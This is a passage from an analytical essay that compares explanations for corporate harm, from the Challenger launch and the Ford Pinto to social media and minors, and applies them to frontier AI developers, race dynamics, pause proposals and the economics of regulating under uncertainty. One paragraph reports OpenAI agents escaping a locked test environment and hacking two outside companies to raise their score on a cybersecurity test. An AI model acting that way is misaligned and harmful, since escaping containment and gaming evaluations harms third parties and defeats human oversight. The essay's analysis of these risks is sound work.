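The evidence about the public statements is therefore strong. Like the cigarette companies, ExxonMobil gained if its customers and their governments stayed in doubt. A company that sincerely thought the benefits of oil were worth the warming could have said so openly, so a difference in values explains the statements poorly. It explains the sale of oil better. Governments and drivers have had the same forecasts since about 1990 and have kept buying oil, so we cannot conclude that better information would have stopped the sales or that one company was the only cause.

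### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch, because cold stiffens rubber. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F (2°C).

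The federal commission on the Challenger disaster found schedule pressure and broken rules. To the sociologist Diane Vaughan, this looked like what criminologists call amoral calculation, in which managers under competitive pressure break the law unless the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes this model, which is close to the incentive explanation. She told *Columbia Magazine*, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had gone looking for a case of misconduct and thought she had found one.

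Vaughan changed her mind about the Challenger launch after reading the original documents. Some of the apparent violations turned out to follow NASA's rules, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts. For instance, the commission had taken "waivers" to mean that managers recklessly set requirements aside, but a waiver was a formal procedure with its own analysis. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how damage to the O-rings came to be accepted as normal. After each flight with damaged seals, engineers and managers studied the damage together, judged it an acceptable risk and flew again, and every safe return seemed to prove them right. She calls this the normalisation of deviance, and concludes that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct".

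The reasoning she describes is easy to fall into. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance that the first 24 flights were all safe. Those flights were good evidence that the risk on a typical day was below about one in ten, but almost no evidence about the risk of launching on a day colder than any before.

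Vaughan's critics have a serious case. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that she treats the organisation as a machine, which makes the disaster look inevitable and leaves nobody responsible. In his view, people made irresponsible choices, and a stronger commitment to safety would have prevented the accident. Allan McDonald, who had directed the booster project at Thiokol, refused to sign the recommendation to launch and later wrote a memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, draws on the memoir and takes a somewhat different view of the disaster from Vaughan's. The gradual drift of earlier years also explains less about the evening before the launch, when experts warned of the danger that killed the crew.

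The commission believed that Thiokol had changed its advice to please a major customer. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, first supported his engineers that evening, but voted to launch after a senior colleague told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". His two judgments can be compared unusually directly because he had the same data both times and only the role from which he judged them had changed.

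Vaughan's account fits the fact that the engineers had accepted damaged seals on earlier flights. Their evidence linking leaks to cold was also weak, since gas had leaked past the seals on a warm day too. NASA's managers were not flying on the shuttle, but a disaster would ground the fleet and could end their careers, so they had strong reasons not to gamble knowingly. Almost no one thinks they would have launched if they had known that the seals would fail.

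By the definition used here, the ignorance explanation fits. But the managers had the warning and explained it away under pressure to keep to a schedule and keep a contract, so incentives shaped what they sincerely believed. Vaughan's findings are strong evidence against deliberate wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence against this influence of incentives.

### The Ford Pinto

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle and could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicised a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks, $11 a vehicle or about $137 million in all, with the deaths, burns and wrecked cars that would be avoided, which Ford's staff valued at about $49.5 million. Many people still see this as the textbook case of a company that put a price on its customers'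 lives and let them die in fires rather than pay for a fix.

The Ford memo shows the risk of relying on documents to infer motives. Ford's staff wrote it for federal regulators who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered all American cars and light trucks, not just the Pinto, and used a value for a human life that the regulators had published. It also counted the harm to other people in full, which a company indifferent to that harm would have no reason to do in private. But Ford wanted to defeat the rule, and the low value for a life helped its argument.

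Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. The Pinto came out of the routine work of separate departments, within a wider network of regulators and other firms. This resembles Gogoll's insurance company, where nobody combined what different people knew.

Their argument does more to rule out a villain than to rule out incentives. Departments follow routines because someone set targets for cost and weight, and if nobody set a comparable target for fires, that omission also needs explaining. Unlike Gogoll's insurers, Ford's staff might have caught the problem quickly if the company had paid the full cost of each burned car.

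Other American makers of the time also put fuel tanks behind the rear axle. If firms with similar payoffs and similar knowledge all made the same choice, comparing them cannot show whether the cause was shared ignorance or a shared incentive. Ford's 1978 recall of the Pinto doesn't help much either, because by then regulators were already moving against the car and the publicity was terrible.

### Social media and minors

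American courts are now hearing a similar dispute while the product is still on the market. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that an employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook, now called Meta, replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

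Both statements can be accurate. The research shows that staff were studying the harm and had found signs of it. It does not show that Instagram caused the harm, because teenagers may not know what makes them unhappy. An answer that is true on average also doesn't help the teenagers for whom the effect is bad.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors decided that the companies had been negligent, had known their platforms could harm minors, and had failed to warn users adequately. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and, after finding "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to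 Meta. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws on child exploitation.

Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home and that none of her therapists had blamed social media. YouTube said it was closer to television than to a social network, and that she had averaged a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not its sole cause (*Hindustan Times*, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). Federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers attacked design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

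In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). NewsRadio WFLA reported in July that both companies had appealed (*Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

The jury's findings are moderate evidence that the companies knew of a risk, and much weaker evidence about how many children the platforms have harmed. The jurors heard the companies' side for weeks and deliberated for more than 40 hours. But they were not unanimous, they already knew that Kaley had become ill, and they saw documents that lawyers had chosen.

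Comparing the companies has been of little use so far because their incentives are so similar. TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, make their money as Meta and YouTube do, from advertising that depends on people's attention. Any of the four might also fear losing young users to a rival if it made its own feed less absorbing. The trials may supply the missing evidence by changing those incentives. If the companies redesign their products for minors once juries make them pay, even though their own research has found nothing new, then incentives had been the obstacle. The ignorance explanation will become more plausible if researchers produce clearer evidence of harm and the companies act before any court forces them to.

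### What the cases support

| Case | Explanation that fits best | Strength of the evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol: harm to workers | Incentive | Strong | Much of it comes from historians critical of the companies |
| Leaded petrol: harm to the public | Ignorance that the companies' incentives prolonged | Fairly strong | Most health experts in 1925 also wanted more proof |
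| CFCs: first release | Ignorance, at the limits of foresight | Very strong | Nobody knows what informed producers would have done |
| CFCs: continued production, 1974 to 1988 | Incentive | Moderate | The science was unsettled, and stronger evidence and better payoffs arrived together |
| ExxonMobil: public doubt about warming | Incentive | Strong | The public archive is incomplete |
| ExxonMobil: continued sale of oil | Incentive, shared with customers and governments | Moderate | Many informed people judged the benefits worth it |
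| *Challenger* | Ignorance, through a sincere belief that pressure helped to create | Moderate | Engineers gave a specific warning the night before |
| Ford Pinto | Scattered responsibility, with incentives in the background | Weak | The best-known document is not about the Pinto |
| Social media and minors | Incentive | Weak to moderate | The size of the harm is in dispute, and the companies have appealed |

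## Which explanation fits today's AI developers

Historians needed lawsuits and leaked files to find out what the cigarette and oil companies knew. The heads of the leading AI companies say openly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they keep building it. This is weak evidence of their motives, because a company's public statements show only what it wants others to believe. Such statements are more useful when compared with what the company did.

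The table shows what each explanation predicts about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of the day.

| Explanation | What leaders say about the risk | What they do when evidence of danger grows | How they treat a limit that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It is small | Slow down, even if rivals do not | See no need for it until the evidence arrives |
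| Incentive | It is serious, at least in private | Carry on for as long as rivals do | Welcome it if they fear rivals, oppose it if they simply profit while others bear the harm |
| Value | It is serious but worth taking | Carry on, unless the evidence is very strong | Oppose it, or accept a short one |

### What the developers know

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, quote all three statements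 in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

These estimates are no lower than those of the wider field. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 5%. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10% or more. The comparison is rough because Amodei's figure includes disasters other than extinction, but the people running the companies plainly know about the danger.

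Some AI developers may not know the arguments for worrying about AI. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry more, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them. More information might not change many minds, since four months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament barely moved either side.

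The simple form of the ignorance explanation fails, at least for the leaders of AI developers, because they name the risk, assign it a substantial probability and continue development. Anyone who wants to keep the explanation has to argue that these leaders don't believe their own statements.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on half-held beliefs

Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary psychology explains most of the race to build AI, and that the game-theoretic explanation is "somewhat overdoing things". They accept that some people do reason game-theoretically. An OpenAI researcher may think that if she quits, OpenAI will build the technology anyway, and that if OpenAI closes, Google will, so she may as well take the large salary. They also quote Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. Musk said in 2025 that it was happening whether or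 not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

Yudkowsky and Soares think habit is part of the explanation, because AI researchers have discussed numbers like a 10% chance of catastrophe among themselves for so long that the numbers no longer shock them. That chance is 10,000 times as high as the 1 in 100,000 that bridge engineers aim to stay below for serious structural failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the researchers to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate about a hundred times higher than the one their profession later achieved with simple monitoring standards. The anaesthetists had the information, having studied safety extensively, but they had grown used to a rate that looked good compared with the rest of surgery.

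The anaesthetists show that people can know a risk precisely and not treat it as a problem, even without a race. But their reforms came in the 1980s, when their malpractice insurance had become very expensive, so a change in incentives may have helped to break the habit. The bridge comparison is also weaker than it seems. A patient may sensibly accept an operation with a 10% chance of death if the disease is worse, and people who hold the value explanation think AI is that kind of gamble. But unlike the patient, most of the people AI developers put at risk have not agreed to it.

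Yudkowsky and Soares also point to optimism. People who start bold companies tend to overrate their chances, and a first-time builder who puts the chance of trouble at 20% is probably guessing low. They say that they spoke to many of the founders beforehand, and that the people who fully accepted the danger did not start AI companies. This selection effect makes agreement among developers weak evidence about the danger.

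Their most distinctive claim is that many leaders only half believe their own warnings. In 2015, talking about the end of the world could bring money and respect from funders who took the idea seriously, but hardly anyone pictured it happening to their own family. People can accept an argument without expecting its conclusion the way they expect traffic when crossing a road.

This is hard to test, because a half-held belief is compatible with almost anything a person says, but it does suggest that a vivid event should move leaders more than an argument or a probability. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its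 training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had been writing about the danger for eleven years. But the breach also exposed OpenAI to regulators and angry companies, so the evidence and the incentives changed together, as they did for DuPont.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that AI researchers now justify the race by pointing to China, which is not the reason OpenAI's founders gave. They are right about China, but fear of a rival played a part from the start. Musk helped to found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do with very powerful AI.

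If leaders would stop once they fully took in what they say, the ignorance explanation still fits them. Their ignorance would be shared denial of the kind Bénabou describes, and money and status would explain why they only half believe what they say.

### Whether developers simply disagree with their critics

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks neither a trap nor self-deception is needed to explain what AI developers are doing. He set out the value explanation in May 2025, in the comments under *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He started from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society weighs faster growth against a one-time chance of extinction and stops when the extra risk outweighs the extra gain. Barnett argued that each AI company already counts much of what society would count. Extinction would kill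 the company's own engineers and investors, so it can't push that harm onto other people as a factory can with its waste, and the main benefits, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would reach nearly everyone. In his view, companies that move at different speeds just disagree about how fast the risk rises and how much growth is worth.

His argument works if nobody gets anything extra for winning. Suppose everyone gains 10 if AI goes well and loses 90 in a catastrophe. Everyone should then accept a chance of catastrophe up to 10%, whether they run a company or drive a bus. But if winning brings the company head another 10 in wealth and power, their limit rises to 20/110, or about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, building AI is a good bet for the company head and a bad one for everyone else, even though the company head would also die in a catastrophe.

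A reply to Barnett described how rivals push the risk up further. The least worried company sets the level from which the others start, and a company that expects its competitors to take a risk anyway counts only the risk it adds. If the first company accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe and five others each add three percentage points, the total reaches 20%, which none of the six would have accepted alone.

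Carl Shulman, who helped build the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, argued elsewhere in the thread that a closer race is more dangerous because it leaves less slack for safety when it matters. He therefore opposed a pause by the United States alone and favoured an agreement between states. Another commenter objected that China might also pause if it had less reason to hurry, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman agreed that this was possible but still expected the gap to close.

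The two sides disagreed less than they first seemed to. The reply to Barnett granted that most AI companies would not want a permanent ban even if they had no rivals, because they think the benefits exceed the risks. It claimed only that leaders who expect to build very powerful AI would like a year or two for testing before the most dangerous steps. Barnett granted that a small lead can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy and that competition speeds things up, but he doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. Because whether to build AI and how fast to build it are separate decisions, the value explanation can be right about the first and wrong about the second.

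Barnett also proposed a test. If companies wanted everyone to hold back but felt unable to stop alone, he said, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone, while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. As far as he knew, no company was lobbying for such measures.

### The companies ask for limits

Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down automated AI research. They gave the incentive explanation themselves, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

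akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signers, 867 of them named. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

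The signers were still a small minority. Zvi reproduces a count from the first evening that divides signatures by staff listed on LinkedIn, giving 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. The Google figure is probably too high, since it seems to divide signatures from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. Little is known about what the other 96% think. Zvi also noticed that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

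The signers also asked only for the means to slow down later, a request that required no sacrifice from them. Soares thought they were playing down the danger, and objected that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin by saying that it could greatly improve commutes. Zvi thought the mild wording had made so many signatures possible.

Seventy signers added comments, and The Decoder, a news site, noted that they disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this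 unless everyone does."

Two of the comments are compatible, although one seems to blame incentives and the other ignorance. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta called the risks "fundamentally a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem". Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will go on doing so when it matters. Dotiwalla does not know how to make AI safe, but a developer who is aware of that has not misjudged the risk, so his comment does not strengthen the ignorance explanation.

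Other comments do describe misjudgment. Matthew Rahtz, who had evaluated AI capabilities at Google for three years, called the recent pace "a shock", and his colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed kept surprising her even as she revised her predictions. Evidently the people building the models were surprised by the pace, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were.

Jeff Klingner of Google and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, both said they signed to create common knowledge. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a public list of names helps because each signer can see that people in rival companies also want restraint. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the list is much less useful, since a company that signed would still gain by racing.

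In the autumn the companies made more specific requests. In September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down enough for safety to keep up. In a second part, published on 30 November, he asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When a new model advanced the frontier, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop its successors. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

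Barnett's observation was accurate when he made it, but it no longer holds for Anthropic, which is asking for a law that would slow both itself and all its competitors. OpenAI has not moved as far, and the signatures of Google and Meta employees do not commit their employers. Barnett expected developers to think the present pace is about right, but a developer that thinks so has no reason to want such a law. The request alone does not show that the companies are in a trap, though, because they might gain something else by asking.

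### Other reasons to ask for limits

Critics immediately objected that the signers could stop by themselves. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky summed up the statement as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing", a remark The AI Daily Brief collected with other hostile reactions. The objection is weak, because a sensible player in a prisoner's dilemma asks for a rule while still doing what it would forbid. Barnett said a trapped company would do the same.

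The same newsletter reports a more serious charge, that leading companies want the government to keep out new competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, as saying that rules aimed at companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Whether the charge fits depends on the rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose it. Compulsory tests and audits could favour the leaders, because rich companies can afford them more easily, although Amodei would require them only above a threshold of computing power.

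Anthropic also supports measures that would mostly hurt competitors that trail it. It wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. In July it did not sign an open letter supporting models whose weights anyone can download, although it says it has never sought a ban on such models. Willison quotes Amodei calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Amodei gives safety reasons for all of these positions. His reasons may be sincere, but the measures would be worth money to Anthropic even if he were wrong about the danger, so they are weak evidence of his motives.

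A third explanation is that the warnings are publicity, since a company that warns about its product's power also advertises it. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history. The timing fits the essays of June and September better than that of 30 November, when the sale was over and Amodei announced a delay. This explanation fits the July statement least, because most of the signers worked for other companies. Publicity may have amplified some warnings, but it doesn't explain why competitors joined in.

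The remaining possibility is that the companies changed their minds. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that humanity would struggle to restrain it at all, a passage Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls his bleakest. He also wrote that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. By September he was calling for a slowdown, and Louis Puel (2026) asked in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* whether he had changed his doctrine.

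In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei attributes the change in Anthropic's position to new evidence. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the company already expected AI to be capable one day of helping to make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It therefore supported only laws that made companies disclose their safety work. He says that this changed in the months before June, above all when the company's Claude Mythos Preview model showed how dangerous AI could be to computer security. "However, now the risks are clearly here", he writes, and he asks for binding rules like those for aircraft. Although this account is convenient, since it makes each of the company's positions right for its time, the dates support it. The model came in April, the first call for a pause mechanism in June, and the OpenAI breach and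 the statement in July.

Changed beliefs and a trap are compatible explanations, as a small extension of the race game shows. Suppose AI is worth 10 to each of two companies if it goes well, the winner of the race gains another 20 and the loser loses 20, and each loses 90 in a catastrophe. The table gives one company's average payoff when both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and after new evidence raises their estimate to 15%.

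| What happens | 5% chance of catastrophe | 15% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | +5 | −5 |
| This company races alone | +24 | +12 |
| Only the rival races | −14 | −22 |

At 5%, both companies are better off if they both race than if they both stop, so neither wants a limit and Barnett is right about them. At 15%, both would prefer that nobody raced, but each still does better by racing whatever the other does. So neither stops, and both start asking for a rule that somebody else will enforce. It would take much more evidence to make either stop on its own.

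This fits the record from May 2025 to November 2026 better than any single reading. It means that Barnett was right about how the companies saw things in 2025, if their silence then was sincere, but that his explanation no longer fits. The main doubt is whether the companies would accept an actual limit, with inspectors, on terms that did not favour them, which no government has yet offered.

### The people who left

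Employees who resign over safety have seen the same internal evidence as the colleagues who stay, so missing information does not explain their disagreement. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than to anyone building such systems. He signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee.

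Most departures are hard to interpret, because people who leave may be angry, ambitious or tired. People who give something up are easier to believe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September, and has since pledged to donate his shares, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. Neither man gains financially by exaggerating the danger.

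A few resignations among many thousands of employees show that a well-informed insider can conclude that the work is going too fast, but not that those who stay are wrong or insincere. Acting on that conclusion means giving up a salary and shares that rise in value if the company wins. Someone who stays can also reason, like the researcher whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, that leaving would not slow the company by a day. Resignations also leave the company with a more confident staff, as Rotblat's did at the Manhattan Project.

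### What the companies have done alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down, which counts against the strictest form of the incentive explanation, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI paused training after the July breach. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on security and alignment by January.

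Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Anthropic loses less than six weeks, however, because smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. A purely selfish company might also delay a little to do some of the work, because it makes the models harder to steal. Anthropic's engineers have fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems and moved sensitive training to isolated computers.

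The race models allow for some restraint. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader can take as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic was at or near the front in November, and Zvi put OpenAI's newest model level with Anthropic's on one index and three points behind on another. Amodei adds that restraint can benefit a company. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this mechanism but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. He also disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and says it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

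The companies' own safety rules allow them to change their safeguards in response to rivals. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to say publicly what it was doing, and to check that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Under a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate protection, on the grounds that this would add little risk. It would then tell the public the total level of risk and press the government to act.

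These clauses are unusually good evidence because they record in advance what the companies would do if their rivals behaved differently, which historians normally have to guess. They also rest on the same reasoning as the reply to Barnett, in which each company counts only what it adds itself. A company that thought the risk worth taking regardless of its rivals would not need these clauses.

Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough measure of how much rivals matter. Since November the company has barred each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, apart from safety work. It wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If Amodei means what he says, competition prevents Anthropic from waiting the extra 46 to 76 days on its own. Sceptics can read the same gap as a sign that the company recommends a longer wait than it is willing to accept.

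One of them is the mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls the promise of 14 days lame in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that it will take six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off to reach the most dangerous point, so the 14-day waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. If the danger is as great as Amodei has estimated, it is hard to call that proportionate, and fear of rivals explains why the wait is so short better than ignorance does.

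Anthropic's rivals did not slow down in the weeks before it announced the delay. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. If Google and OpenAI keep up their pace, Anthropic will have to choose in January between resuming on schedule and falling further behind. If it resumes before meeting its own security and alignment standards, competition will be the most likely reason. If it extends the delay and loses a significant number of customers as a result, that would be the first strong evidence that a frontier developer can act on its beliefs while others race.

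## Arguments from ignorance about when to regulate

Anthropic wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait is useful only if people learn something from it or use the time to prepare. Governments must also judge whether a delay would be useful for any other technology whose effects nobody can foresee, and people who agree that the effects are unforeseeable give them opposite advice.

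The American government warned in its 2025 AI Action Plan against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*, quote the plan and draw the opposite conclusion. They say governments should act now because it is early, before society depends on AI too heavily to change it, which makes the Collingridge dilemma a reason to act quickly.

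### The premises that people leave out

People who argue for precaution start from the claim that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. To conclude that developers should hold it back, they must also assume that the harm might be severe and irreversible, that people will learn about the harm or find protection against it while they wait, and that the benefits lost by waiting are smaller than the harm that waiting may prevent.

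"Permissionless innovation" is the principle that people may try out new technologies without asking permission, unless somebody shows that serious harm will follow. Its defenders also start from ignorance about a technology's effects, but they have to assume that people can correct harms as they appear, that they will discover those harms mainly through use, and that whoever suffers has accepted the risk or will be compensated. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes one version from the investor Martin Casado, who wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems.

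Without further premises, arguments from ignorance for and against early regulation both assume a probability that nobody has. Someone who ignores a harm until there is evidence of it treats its probability as zero. Someone who always picks the option with the least bad worst case gives a possible disaster as much weight as a certain one. That rule also gives strange results when both options are dangerous. If a technology might prevent a pandemic worse than anything it could cause, the rule would require its release, however unlikely the pandemic.

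### What a period of waiting is worth

Suppose using a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but releasing it has a 30% chance of causing a one-off, irreversible harm of 50. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average.

If one period of waiting would reveal whether the harm is real, society could then release the technology only if it was safe. Waiting would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so society should wait. But if only release can reveal the harm, society would face the same 30% chance of harm after waiting, with one period of benefits left. Releasing the technology then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a society that waited would never release it. Waiting would be worth nothing, so society should release the technology now.

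The advantage of release in that case does not come from learning, because people discover that the harm is real only after it has happened. Learning through use is valuable only if people can act on what they learn. Suppose instead that the harm is 25 for each period of use and ends when use ends. The first period is then worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 on average. After it, people know whether the harm is real, and 70% of the time they continue and gain another 10. This adds 7 on average, for a total of 9.5.

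| If the harm is real, it is | People find out | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, once, and permanent | As time passes | 5 | 7 |
| 50, once, and permanent | Only through use | 5 | 0 |
| 25 per period, ending when use ends | As time passes | 9.5 | 7 |
| 25 per period, ending when use ends | Only through use | 9.5 | 2.5 |

With these figures, waiting is best only when the harm is permanent and time alone reveals it. A reversible harm would have to exceed 33 per period to justify waiting.

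Two people can also agree on every figure and still disagree about what to do. If the harm is permanent and time reveals it, society should wait whenever the chance of harm is above 25%, but if only use reveals it, society should release the technology at any chance up to 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the decision therefore depends on whether waiting would reveal the harm. Waiting might also reveal a real harm only some of the time. If society then released the technology whenever it found no harm, waiting would beat immediate release only if it exposed a real harm more than 83% of the time.

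The example so far assumes that the decision-maker counts all the harm. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm expects 18.5 from releasing now and 8.5 from waiting, even if waiting would reveal everything. It would wait only if it bore more than about 43 of the 50 units of harm. A developer can therefore agree that waiting would settle the question and still choose to release.

### Whether time or use does the teaching

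The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point about irreversible choices in a 1974 paper on developing wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If better information is on the way, even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should be slower to build than a simple sum of expected costs and benefits suggests. Arrow and Fisher called the advantage of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". In the example, a planner who overlooked the information that would arrive later would value waiting at 0 instead of 7.

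In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up adoption only when a disaster looks unlikely.

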